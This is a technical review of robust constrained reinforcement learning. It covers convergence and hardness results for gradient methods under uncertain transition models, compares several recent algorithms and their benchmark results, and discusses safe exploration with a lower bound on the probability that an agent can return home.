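Most algorithms for large problems improve a policy in small steps along the gradient of the objective. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) explain why such methods became the main option for robust constrained MDPs in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. Budgets make dynamic programming unreliable, because the best way to continue from a state can depend on more than the state itself. Linear programming is also hard to apply when the model is uncertain, because a robust MDP is not a convex problem in the occupancy measure.

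Their first theorem shows that gradient steps can fail even with the right Lagrange multiplier. The gradient of the Lagrangian is the sum of the return's gradient in the model that is worst for return and the cost's gradient, scaled by the multiplier, in the model that is worst for cost. Their example has two models, a multiplier of 1 and a policy that always takes action 2. A small shift towards action 1 would improve the return in one model and raise the cost in the other by amounts that cancel. The combined gradient is therefore the same for both actions in every state, and gradient steps leave the policy unchanged. Always taking action 1 is clearly better, but the method misses this because the gradient describes only small changes and the benefit comes from a large one.

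A slight adjustment to the example makes the bad policy strictly better than all its neighbours. By the theorem, for every discount factor $\gamma$ there is such a problem in which the bad policy falls short by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$. With $\gamma=0.9$ this is about 1.7, where the total cost of each kind can be at most 10. For a suitable budget, the multiplier used in the example also solves the multiplier problem, so searching for a better one doesn't help.

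The 2024 paper proposed avoiding the sum by following only the gradient of whichever requirement the policy currently misses by most. It argued that this method can't get stuck, based on a property called subgradient dominance, which earlier work on robust MDPs had also used.

### A false property

Where two models tie for worst, the slope of the worst-case return jumps, and a subgradient is any weighted average of the competing slopes. For a policy $\pi$, let $G(\pi)$ be the largest gain that a straight-line extrapolation promises, using the subgradient that promises least. The worst-case return $J_{\min}$ has subgradient dominance if, for some constant $D$ and every policy $\pi$,

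$$J_{\min}(\pi^*)-J_{\min}(\pi)\ \le\ D\,G(\pi)$$

When no small step is predicted to bring a gain, $G(\pi)=0$ and $\pi$ must be optimal. An ordinary MDP has this property if the agent can start in any state, with $D=1/((1-\gamma)\min_s\mu(s))$, where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. If $\gamma=0.9$ and the least likely starting state has probability 0.1, $D$ is 100.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, April 2026) showed that the property fails for general uncertainty sets, with a counterexample that needs only two models and no budgets. The agent in it minimises cost. We can describe the states as two rooms and a toll gate that costs 1 to pass. In the first model, action 1 takes the agent to room 1 for free, or keeps it there. Action 2 takes it to room 2, or keeps it there, but the agent must pass through the gate to get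 from room 1 to room 2. In the second model, the rooms swap roles. The agent starts in each room with probability 0.45 and at the gate with probability 0.1, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$.

An agent that always takes action 1 incurs a cost only if it starts at the gate, so its expected cost is 0.1 in both models. An agent that always takes action 2 also incurs a toll if it starts in the wrong room, so its expected cost is $0.1+0.45\times0.9=0.505$. The table gives the worst-case cost of policies that mix the two actions, taking action 1 with the same probability in both rooms.

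| Probability of action 1 | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

The cost rises at first because the agent sometimes goes back, which adds no cost, and then incurs the toll again. Changing the policy in only one room doesn't help either. Taking action 1 a tenth of the time in room 1 lowers the cost in the first model from 0.505 to 0.501, but raises it in the second to 1.13. Kitamura and colleagues prove that a gradient method with a small enough step size $\eta$, started at the bad policy, never moves any action's probability by more than $3\eta$. At the bad policy, $G$ is zero while the excess cost is 0.405, so the inequality fails for every $D$.

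The flawed proof in the 2024 paper used the competing slopes one at a time instead of averaging them. Suppose the slopes are −1 and +1, and the method can step left or right. Each slope alone implies a gain of 1, but their average is zero, which implies no gain.

Subgradient dominance holds if the worst transition model is unique for every policy. This covers problems with known transitions and several possible costs, which include ordinary constrained MDPs. The property also holds if, whenever several models tie for worst, one of them gives every action at least as high a cost as the others. This covers robust MDPs without budgets whose sets are rectangular by state and action. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that the property holds for sets rectangular only by state, but the question is open.

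In general, a problem with rectangular transitions and several budgets satisfies neither condition. To test whether a policy stays within all its budgets, the opponent chooses a budget as well as a model. The choice of budget fixes the costs in every state at once, so the opponent's choices in different states are no longer independent, as rectangularity requires them to be.

### Finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard

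Kitamura and colleagues also prove that no algorithm, gradient-based or not, can solve every such problem efficiently unless P = NP. Even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard when the uncertainty set is rectangular by state and action.

The proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in which the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. A clause such as "A or not B or C" is satisfied when at least one of its three parts is true. In the corresponding decision problem, the opponent first sends the agent to a clause. The agent picks one of the clause's three variables and moves to that variable's state, where it stays and answers "true" or "false" at every step.

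Each clause has its own cost and budget. The cost is highest when the opponent sends the agent to that clause, so this is always the worst model for that budget. The agent then stays within the budget only if it picks a variable whose answer makes the clause true. A policy therefore meets all the budgets exactly when its answers satisfy every clause. With $\gamma=0.9$, each budget is about 8.18, and if no choice of answers satisfies every clause, every policy exceeds some budget by at least 0.37. An algorithm that allowed violations smaller than this would still have to solve 3-SAT.

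The number of budgets in this construction grows with the number of clauses, so the proof does not cover problems with only one or two budgets. Feasibility is easy to decide with a single budget, because the designer can use the robust Bellman equation to find the lowest achievable worst-case cost and compare it with the budget. The proof does not show whether maximising the return under one budget is also hard.

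The construction also depends on policies without memory. An agent that remembers which clause it came from can change its answer to suit that clause, and so meet every budget whether or not the list is satisfiable. This hardness result therefore doesn't apply when the agent is allowed memory.

A related result holds without budgets, for a finite list of transition models with one model per clause. With $\gamma=0.9$, costs can't exceed 10, and finding a policy whose worst-case cost is within 3.6 of the optimum is NP-hard. According to Kitamura and colleagues, an earlier hardness proof by Ou and Bi for finite sets of models covered only finding the exact optimum. In both of the new results, the worst-case cost of a given policy and the gradient of that cost are easy to compute, so the hardness comes entirely from searching for a good policy.

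### Which convergence guarantees still stand

Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed in 2023 that gradient descent solves robust MDPs with any compact uncertainty set. The claim is false in general, though it holds for sets that are rectangular by state and action. The 2024 paper corrects an error in their proof, but its new proof contains the error about averaged slopes.

An erratum at the start of the 2024 paper withdraws the theorem that every stationary point is optimal. It also withdraws the main result, which relied on that theorem to guarantee a near-optimal policy after roughly $1/\epsilon^4$ evaluations. It does not withdraw the theorem on cancelling gradients, which does not use the faulty step. Multiplier methods already had weaker guarantees. According to Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, a 2022 method by Wang, Miao and Zou provably reaches a stationary point, but that point may be a bad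 one.

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) guarantees a policy that stays within every budget and comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ updates. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) do not discuss this result, so it has to be judged by its assumptions. One assumption is that the optimal policy stays below every budget by a known margin. Without that margin, the theorem requires on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ updates and allows the policy to exceed budgets by up to $\epsilon$.

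Another assumption limits the uncertainty set. For some $\beta<1$, every model $P$ in the set and the nominal model $P_0$ must satisfy

$$\gamma\,P(s'\mid s,a)\le\beta\,P_0(s'\mid s,a)$$

Under this condition, no model may make any transition more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as the nominal model does, which is 11% more likely at $\gamma=0.9$ and 1% at $\gamma=0.99$. This is much stricter than Ganguly and colleagues' explanation that the nominal model must allow every transition the other models allow. The delivery robot's Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.02 breaks the condition at $\gamma=0.9$, since its worst distribution raises the chance of getting stuck from 0.10 to 0.16.

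The theorem also assumes that a single policy minimises the paper's surrogate objective, the larger of the scaled main cost and the greatest budget overrun, from every starting state. The 3-SAT problems show how this can fail. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, an agent that starts in that variable's state does best to answer "true" half the time, which balances the two costs. An agent that starts at the beginning may have to commit to one answer. Hard instances therefore generally violate the assumption, so the theorem doesn't contradict the hardness result.

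The proof assumes even more than this. It takes the cost that is most over budget under the current policy and assumes that the best policy does at least as well on that cost from every state. The stated assumption compares only the largest overrun in each state, so a policy can still do better than the best one on a single cost in some state by doing worse on another. As written, the proof works only if the designer can also rule this out.

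The guarantee of Ma and colleagues survives in a reduced form. Their first version promised convergence to the optimum, but it contained an error that came to light in open review. In the corrected theorem, the return after $T$ updates falls short of the optimum by at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right)+O(c)$$

where $c$ is the largest total-variation distance between two models in the set, at any state and action. Violations of the constraints can be of the same order. The theorem assumes accurate estimates of the worst-case values. It also assumes that every policy, in its worst model, visits every state with at least some minimum frequency.

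More training doesn't reduce the second term. The theorem is compatible with the hardness result because the 3-SAT construction uses models as far apart as possible, with $c=1$. For sets of moderate size, the theorem's guarantee may be very weak. One inequality in the proof multiplies a distance between two distributions of visited states by $2/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this factor is 200, while returns can't exceed 10. By the simulation lemma, a planner that ignores the uncertainty and solves the constrained problem in the nominal model also has an error proportional to $c$. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a non-robust method should have a bound of the same form.

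## Which algorithms handle constraints in the worst case, and how well do they work?

NP-hardness describes the worst instances of a problem, so an algorithm may still do well on the instances that arise in practice. Every algorithm below repeatedly computes the worst-case return and costs of its current policy, which is easy for rectangular sets. The algorithms differ in how they use these values to improve the policy.

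### Robust Lagrangian methods

The earliest attempts used worst-case values in algorithms designed for a known model. In 2020, Russel, Benosman and van Baar did this with the ordinary policy gradient, and Mankowitz and coauthors did it for continuous control with misspecified physics. Both groups handled the constraints with Lagrange multipliers.

Sun, He and colleagues (2024) call both methods heuristics in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, because the updates don't account for how the worst model changes with the policy. The policy gradient at a state depends on the value of each action and on how often the policy visits the state. To improve a worst-case return, an algorithm has to calculate both under the worst model. A method that uses the worst model only for the action values may update the policy in the wrong direction.

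In 2022, Wang, Miao and Zou used the correct gradient for problems with finitely many states and actions. Their method's error falls in proportion to $1/T^{1/4}$ after $T$ updates, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates. The method may still stop at a bad policy, and it can break the constraints during training. Bossens and Nitanda (2025) say in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a 2023 Lyapunov-based method by Russel and coauthors also converges only to a local optimum.

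Bossens and Nitanda keep the multipliers but train the policy against a single opponent. They update the policy with a form of mirror descent, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The opponent is a transition model, updated in a similar way within the uncertainty set to make the total of reward and multiplier-weighted cost as bad as possible.

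The opponent must choose one model for both reward and cost, so it can ignore a constraint whose multiplier is low. For example, the robot from the previous section must spend some time in a service bay. If the multiplier on service is below 1, the opponent does the most damage by making the bay easy to enter, which is the best case for the service requirement. It switches to the model with a full bay only when the multiplier rises above 1.

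Bossens and Nitanda prove that the error falls in proportion to $1/T$ when all values are exact, and to $1/T^{1/3}$ when the algorithm estimates them from samples. Given the NP-hardness result, some problems either make the constants in such rates enormous or violate the assumptions behind them.

### Improving the policy, then projecting it

Sun and colleagues do without multipliers. Their method, robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), starts each round by looking for two transition models. One gives the current policy its lowest return and the other gives it its highest cost. The round then has two steps:

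1. Among policies close to the current one, find the policy with the largest estimated gain in the first model. "Close" means an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most $\delta$.
2. Find the policy nearest to that one which meets the budget, according to an estimate in the second model.

Constrained policy optimisation, an older method, tries to raise expected return and meet the budget in a single step. If the current policy is over budget, there may be no policy close to it that meets the budget, and the method then has no solution. Handling the two aims in separate steps avoids this.

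Both estimates use the current policy's worst models, although the new policy may have different ones. Sun and colleagues bound the resulting error at every update, but the bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.001$, it allows the worst-case return to fall by 89 in a single update, even though no return can exceed 10. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

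### Searching for the highest attainable return

The remaining methods avoid adding the gradients of return and cost, which can cancel. Kitamura and colleagues use the epigraph form, which treats the return as one more requirement. For a target return $y$, the largest shortfall of a policy is

$$\Delta_y(\pi)=\max\Big\{\,y-J_{\min}(\pi),\ \max_i\big[C_{i,\max}(\pi)-d_i\big]\Big\}$$

where $J_{\min}$ is the worst-case return and $C_{i,\max}$ is the worst-case value of cost $i$. The target is attainable if some policy has a shortfall of zero or less, and the highest attainable target is the constrained optimum.

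The algorithm finds that target by bisection. It tests the midpoint of the possible range, keeps the upper half if that target is attainable and the lower half if it isn't, and repeats. In the service example, the robot can guarantee a return of 1.70 and the required 0.1 of service by asking for the bay 45% of the time. A target of 1.75 is too high, because the robot could ask at most 38% of the time, which guarantees only 0.091 of service. The search converges to 1.727, the optimum that a multiplier could not find.

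For each target, an inner search minimises the shortfall by following the gradient of whichever requirement the policy misses by most. Kitamura and colleagues have withdrawn their convergence theorem for this search. If the search gets stuck at a bad policy, the bisection rejects an attainable target and never tries it again.

Ganguly and colleagues object that the bisection works only with perfect estimates, but this is too strong. Kitamura and colleagues prove that if the inner search is within $e_1$ of the smallest shortfall and the evaluations are within $e_2$ of the truth, then after $K$ rounds the error is at most

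$$2(e_1+e_2)+\frac{H}{2^K},\qquad H=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

This result does not depend on the withdrawn theorem. The difficulty is in making $e_1$ small.

### Minimising the larger of two terms

Ganguly and colleagues replace the series of targets with one minimisation. They state the objective as a main cost $C_0$ to be kept low. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, for example, the main cost of a step can be 1 minus the reward, so that $C_0$ lies between 0 and $H$. Their surrogate objective is

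$$\Phi(\pi)=\max\Big\{\frac{C_0(\pi)}{\lambda},\ \max_i\big[C_i(\pi)-d_i\big]\Big\}$$

where each cost takes its own worst case. When a policy is far over budget, the second term is larger and the algorithm reduces the overrun. Otherwise it reduces the main cost.

With $\lambda=2H/\epsilon$, the policy that minimises $\Phi$ exceeds no budget by more than $\epsilon$. To see why, let $\pi^*$ be the best feasible policy. It exceeds no budget and its main cost is at most $H$, so $\Phi(\pi^*)\le H/\lambda=\epsilon/2$. The minimiser $\hat\pi$ can't score worse than $\pi^*$, so none of its overruns is larger than $\epsilon/2$. Its main cost is no higher than that of $\pi^*$ either, since

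$$\frac{C_0(\hat\pi)}{\lambda}\le\Phi(\hat\pi)\le\Phi(\pi^*)=\frac{C_0(\pi^*)}{\lambda}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, we have $H=10$ and $\lambda=200$. The proof also works with half that value, $\lambda=100$. A designer who can't accept any overrun can tighten each budget by $\epsilon$ first, as long as some policy still meets the tighter budgets.

If the designer uses the negative of a positive return as the main cost, the first term is negative, so the algorithm works on the constraints even when the policy is slightly under budget.

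Reaching the minimum of $\Phi$ is the hard part, because gradient steps can get stuck here too. A large $\lambda$ also magnifies small errors in the minimisation. If the algorithm stops 0.01 above the minimum and $\lambda=200$, the main cost can be 2 higher than that of $\pi^*$, on a scale with a maximum of 10.

The algorithm, robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), takes mirror-descent steps on whichever term is largest, using the worst model for that term. It returns the policy with the lowest $\Phi$ found during the run.

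For continuous states, Ganguly and colleagues define the uncertainty set with an integral probability metric. If the value function is a weighted sum of known features, the worst case over a suitable set of this kind is the nominal value plus the set's radius times the length of the weight vector. The robust update therefore takes little more computation than the ordinary one. With neural networks, they add a similar penalty on the weights, but they have no convergence guarantee for this version.

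### Taking turns

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, by Ma and colleagues, adapts CRPO, an older method for known models. At each update, CRPO improves a violated constraint if there is one, and otherwise improves the return. Near a constraint's limit, it can keep switching between the two, and it doesn't record its best feasible policy.

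Ma and colleagues add a target for the return, as in the epigraph form, but adjust it during training instead of by bisection. If the policy meets all constraints and the target to within a tolerance, the algorithm saves the policy and sets the target to its return. If a constraint is violated, the algorithm takes a step to reduce the violation. If only the return is too low, it takes a step to improve the return.

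In the first case, the published pseudocode changes the target but not the policy. With exact evaluations, the same policy would pass again at the next update, and training would stall. An implementation has to set the target above the current return or update the policy anyway.

### Limits on the peak cost

A budget on total cost allows a single very bad moment if the rest of the episode goes well. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the peak cost instead, which is the highest cost at any step of an episode. They estimate it with a recursion:

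$$V(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[(1-\gamma)\,c(s,a)+\gamma\max\big\{c(s,a),\ \mathbb E_{s'}[V(s')]\big\}\Big]$$

If outcomes are certain and $\gamma=1$, this equals the highest cost along the path. With $\gamma<1$, later peaks count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a cost of 10 that is 200 steps ahead counts as about 1.3.

When outcomes or actions are random, the recursion averages over the possibilities, so a budget on $V$ doesn't limit the peak cost of every episode. In an example from the paper, an agent can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5, after which it faces the same choice again. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a peak budget of 0.4, the best policy that satisfies the constraint continues with probability 0.8, so the peak cost is 0.5, above the budget, in 80% of episodes.

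Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use this example to show that peak constraints can have a duality gap even when the model is known. The best allowed policy earns about 25.7, while pricing the constraint gives an upper bound of 64.8. (The printed proof arrives at a multiplier of −152, though multipliers can't be negative. Correcting a sign gives 152 and leaves both values unchanged.)

They therefore use the surrogate of Ganguly and colleagues, with the overrun of the peak budget as the second term. The same short proof bounds the overrun of $V$ at the surrogate's minimum. To train neural networks, they combine the penalty on weights with proximal policy optimization, which limits how far each update can change the policy. They leave convergence guarantees for future work.

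### Tests inside the training range

These algorithms have been tested on gridworlds, other small invented problems and simulated control tasks. Most of the tests use only disturbances within the range that the algorithm trained for. Such tests can show that an algorithm solves the problem it was given, but not that the uncertainty set was large enough for a real machine.

Kitamura and colleagues generated three groups of random problems with five budgets and ran each test with ten random seeds. The uncertainty set was a set of five models in one group, a Kullback–Leibler ball in another and a single model in the third. The epigraph method quickly found a feasible policy with a low main cost in all three groups. A Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy with the Kullback–Leibler balls, and averaging that method's successive policies failed with the set of five models. The withdrawal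 of the convergence theorem doesn't affect these measurements, but random problems may be much easier than the hard cases in the proofs.

Sun and colleagues tested RCPO on three small problems with Kullback–Leibler sets. They compared it with a similar projection method that trusts the nominal model and with robust value iteration, which ignores the constraint. Each problem required a minimum total of some benefit:

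- In a betting game with a minimum of 2.5, only RCPO met the requirement throughout training. Its return was close to that of robust value iteration, which is the best any policy can guarantee without the constraint.
- On a frozen lake with a minimum of 0.7, only RCPO met the requirement, and it earned more than the nominal method.
- On a chain of states with a minimum of 6, all three methods met the requirement, so the test said little about safety. The nominal method settled on a worse policy.

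Bossens and Nitanda compared their policies with those from robust constrained versions of two other policy-gradient methods, using test models from the uncertainty set. They report that their policies had significantly better returns after penalties for broken constraints, both on average and in the worst case.

Ganguly and colleagues give the most detailed figures, comparing RNPG with the epigraph method on four small problems. In the first, a swimmer earns the most reward at the dangerous end of a river. The second is a randomly generated problem with 15 states and 20 actions, and the last two are four-by-four grids with random hazards. The table shows the epigraph method's results at $\gamma=0.99$, the value that RNPG used.

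| Problem | Requirement | RNPG: return; constraint total | Epigraph: return; constraint total | Seconds: RNPG; epigraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | cost at most 42.5 | 102.1; 42.2 | 121.2; 48.1 | 48.6; 228.7 |
| Random problem | benefit at least 90 | 208.1; 98.7 | 100.6; 108.3 | 78.4; 316.2 |
| Frozen lake | cost at most 52.5 | 109.2; 39.2 | 60.3; 57.7 | 160.3; 561.5 |
| Garbage collection | cost at most 52.5 | 172.2; 22.1 | 142.5; 55.6 | 177.1; 400.1 |

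RNPG satisfied the constraint on all four problems, while the epigraph method satisfied it on only one. On the river problem, the epigraph method achieved a higher return by exceeding the constraint limit by 5.6. RNPG achieved a higher return on the other three problems.

RNPG was also faster. On the river it took 48.6 seconds, while the epigraph method took from 190.5 seconds at $\gamma=0.9$ to 290.2 at $\gamma=0.995$. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this mainly to RNPG not using a binary search. But they gave each method 1,000 policy updates in total, so most of the difference must come from the time per update.

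Several details weaken this comparison. The list of settings gives the river a budget of 42, which RNPG's cost of 42.2 would exceed. Rewards on the river and the two grids never exceed 1, so no discounted return at $\gamma=0.99$ can exceed 100, yet most of the reported returns for these problems do. The returns are therefore on some other scale, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

The size of the uncertainty set is also unclear. As printed, the worst-case calculation for the river multiplies the nominal probability of each next state by $e^{V/0.1}$, where $V$ is that state's future cost. If the future cost is 1 higher, this multiplier is about 22,000 times larger. The opponent can then send the swimmer almost anywhere the nominal model allows, which makes the worst case much harsher than a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.1 would.

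RNPG used $\lambda=50$ on every problem. With that value and $H=100$, the short proof allows an overrun of up to 2 even at the surrogate's minimum, so the theory doesn't explain why RNPG stayed within its budgets.

For continuous states, Ganguly and colleagues used CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. During testing, they added random noise of up to 0.04 to each next state, the same size as in training. They set a cost budget of 200.

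| Method | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 495.2 | 294.6 |
| Maximum-form surrogate | 494.8 | 177.8 |
| Maximum-form surrogate, natural gradient | 495.0 | 198.0 |
| Robust CRPO | 488.1 | 213.5 |
| Epigraph | 114.8 | 53.8 |

Here robustness reduced the return only slightly. The first surrogate method cut the constraint cost by 40% and lowered the return by less than 1. The epigraph method also met the budget, although the paper credits only its own methods with doing so. However, the epigraph method never learned to complete an episode, and it took about 24,000 seconds to train, compared with 4,300 to 7,200 for the others.

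Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, under random changes in gravity with a standard deviation of 2.0, then tested it with a standard deviation of 1.5. The constraint set a peak budget of 0.1 for the amount by which the largest joint torque exceeded 0.5. In the test, their robust policy stayed within the budget and earned the highest return of the four methods. During training, two of the other methods had earned more than the robust policy, but they had trained without disturbances.

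### Tests beyond the training range

A few tests change the environment in ways that the training set may not cover. Ma and colleagues trained policies on a grid where every move succeeds, then tested them on a slippery version. A short path to the target runs close to obstacles, and a longer one avoids them. Hitting an obstacle or leaving the grid costs 1, and the budget is 0.2. Their robust method learned the longer path, while CRPO, which assumes the nominal model is correct, learned the short one and risked exceeding the budget when moves slipped. The training set covers these slips only if its radius is large enough for the chance of slipping.

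In the second test, a car has to climb a hill without going faster than 0.06, and each step above that speed adds 1 to the constraint cost. Gravity was then raised by 20%, from 0.0025 to 0.003. Both methods reached the goal under normal gravity, and the robust one had a much lower constraint cost under the stronger gravity. The uncertainty set used in training was a ball around the nominal transition probabilities. Because the car's motion is deterministic, stronger gravity moves the next state to a slightly different place, which is the largest possible change under the ball's distance measure. Unless the states are coarse enough to hide this shift, the worst-case guarantee doesn't cover the test, which makes the robust method's lower cost encouraging.

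Ma and colleagues also tested their method on HalfCheetah with a limit on energy use. A robust method without the constraint scored highest but exceeded the limit. Their method scored higher within the limit than a robust Lagrangian method did. Because their method saves the best feasible policy, its results also varied much less than those of robust CRPO, which picks its final policy at random from those it has saved.

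Sun and colleagues added Gaussian noise to Point Gather, a simulated collecting task, and used neural-network policies. RCPO earned much more reward than two non-robust methods and met its constraint. It is unclear how the noise compares with the uncertainty set.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' CartPole test goes furthest beyond its training conditions. The changes in gravity had a standard deviation of 0.5 in training and 2.0 in the test, so about 62% of test draws changed gravity by more than 1, compared with 5% in training. The cost is zero while the cart is within 1 of the centre, its distance from the centre beyond that, and 10 if the episode ends early. The robust policy had a peak cost of zero, against a budget of 2. A policy trained with the same surrogate but without disturbances also stayed within the budget, but a Lagrangian method didn't. Part of the safety here therefore seems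 to come from the choice of surrogate, and the rest from training with disturbances.

These results required tuning the weight corresponding to $\lambda$. It was 25 for CartPole and 30,000 for HalfCheetah, so the single value of 50 that worked on the four small problems doesn't suit every task.

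## How can an agent explore without losing its way back?

The methods so far take the uncertainty set as given. An agent that learns in the real environment has to collect the data that shrink the set by trying actions whose effects it doesn't yet know. Most exploration algorithms send the agent wherever it has rarely been and assume it can always come back. That assumption holds if the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. An environment where a robot can fall off a bridge and be unable to return is not ergodic.

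### Safety as the ability to return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety for non-ergodic environments. For example, a helicopter might be learning to fly while its operator may end the experiment at any moment. Its exploration is safe if it could still land from wherever it is.

The agent starts in a home state $s_0$ and follows an outward policy $\pi_o$ until a random recall, which comes with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. Its knowledge is a belief, which is a probability distribution over transition models $P$. The outward policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy satisfies

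$$\mathbb E_P\big[\Pr(\text{the agent gets home}\mid P,\pi_o,\pi_r)\big]\ \ge\ \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a safety level such as 0.98, not a chance of error as in earlier sections.

A list of forbidden states and actions can't define safety, because an action can be harmless in one plan and fatal in another. In one of the paper's examples, two policies begin with the same action, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other always ends in a trap. Requiring only that every model contain a return route also fails. If the way back is either up or left and the agent doesn't know which, every model has a route but the agent may still pick the wrong one. The paper's definition therefore requires a single return policy, judged across all models.

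Moldovan and Abbeel show that safety in this sense is NP-hard to decide. They encode a 3-SAT problem in the agent's route home. At each clause, the agent must pass through one of three states, one for each part of the clause, and it gets no further if that part is false. The belief gives equal weight to every way of setting the variables to true or false, so the agent has some chance of getting home only if some setting satisfies every clause. With 50 variables, the probability of getting home can differ by only $2^{-50}$ between a satisfiable problem and an unsatisfiable one, so the result leaves room for good approximations.

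### Replacing a belief by one model

Their approximation is a lower bound on the probability of return. Let $\bar P$ and $\bar r$ be the averages of the transition model and the rewards under the belief, and let $V_P(s)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ under model $P$. Suppose that this total lies between 0 and 1 for every policy, state and model, as a probability of getting home does. Define the correction

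$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb E_P\big[\min\big(0,\ P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

The theorem bounds $\mathbb E_P[V_P(s)]$ from below by the value of $\pi$ in the mean model $\bar P$ with reward $\bar r+\sigma$. The term $\sigma$ is minus the average total-variation distance between $P$ and $\bar P$, so it is never positive and acts as a penalty, similar to the one in the simulation lemma.

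For the proof, let $W(s)=\mathbb E_P[V_P(s)]$ and average the Bellman equation of $\pi$ over the belief. The only awkward term is the average of $P(s'\mid s,a)V_P(s')$, because the transition probability and the value vary together. Writing $P$ as $\bar P+(P-\bar P)$ gives

$$W(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\bar r(s,a)+\sigma^\pi(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s')\Big]$$

$$\sigma^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb E_P\big[\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big)V_P(s')\big]$$

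This is the Bellman equation of $\pi$ in the mean model with reward $\bar r+\sigma^\pi$. If the process is sure to end, the equation has only one solution, so $W$ is the value of $\pi$ in that model.

The exact correction $\sigma^\pi$ is hard to compute because it depends on the policy's value in every model. But since $V_P(s')$ lies between 0 and 1, each product in $\sigma^\pi$ is at least 0 where $P\ge\bar P$ and at least $P-\bar P$ where $P<\bar P$. Each product is therefore at least $\min(0,P-\bar P)$, so $\sigma^\pi\ge\sigma$. Replacing $\sigma^\pi$ with $\sigma$ cannot raise the rewards or the value, which proves the theorem.

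### A step that may be blocked

Suppose the way home is a single step that is passable with probability 0.8 and otherwise permanently blocked. The true probability of return is then 0.8.

In the mean model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of earlier attempts. An agent that fails tries again, so in this model it is certain to get back eventually. This happens because the model treats uncertainty about a fixed fact as randomness redrawn at each attempt.

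The correction fixes this. The step leads home with an average probability of 0.8, but the true probability is 0.8 lower in the blocked case, which contributes $-0.2\times0.8=-0.16$. The agent stays put with an average probability of 0.2, but the true probability is 0.2 lower in the passable case, which contributes another $-0.8\times0.2=-0.16$. The correction therefore totals −0.32 per try. Under the mean model, the agent needs $1/0.8=1.25$ tries on average, so the lower bound is $1-1.25\times0.32=0.6$.

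The exact correction is −0.16 per try, which gives 0.8. The theorem's correction is twice as large because it leaves out the extra chance of getting home in the passable case. For one step that is passable with probability $q$, the bound is $2q-1$, which implies a failure probability of $2(1-q)$, twice the true value. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their grid-world experiments.

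Longer routes make the bound looser. If the way home has 25 steps, each independently passable with probability 0.98, the agent gets home with probability 0.60, but the bound is zero. If a single hidden cause blocks either all 25 steps or none, the true probability rises to 0.98 but the bound stays at zero, because $\sigma$ is computed separately for each state and action.

### Exploring a simulated Mars

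The algorithm applies the theorem twice. It first solves an ordinary MDP for the return policy, with a reward of 1 for reaching home and the correction $\sigma$ elsewhere. The result is a lower bound $v(s)$ on the probability of return from each state. The algorithm then looks for the outward policy with the highest reward plus exploration bonus, subject to

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_o,\bar P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\big((1-\gamma)\,v(s_t)+\gamma\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\ \ge\ \delta$$

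This is a constrained MDP with a known model, so linear programming can solve it. The agent takes one step, updates its belief and plans again. In the published pseudocode, "home" is the state in which the agent replans, so the guarantee covers one plan at a time, and small risks can add up over thousands of plans.

The main experiment simulated a rover on an area of Mars 2 km long and 1 km wide, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. It started with a rough height map from orbit and measured nearby heights more precisely as it drove. The table shows how much 15,000 steps reduced the entropy of the height map, a measure of the remaining uncertainty.

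| Safety level | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon drove into a crater and couldn't get out. Its exploration bonus rewarded it for reaching unknown ground but didn't account for the ground it could no longer explore once it was stuck. The constraint helped because a rover that can return can also go elsewhere. A constraint of 0.98 computed from the mean model alone did as badly as no constraint, for the reason the blocked step shows.

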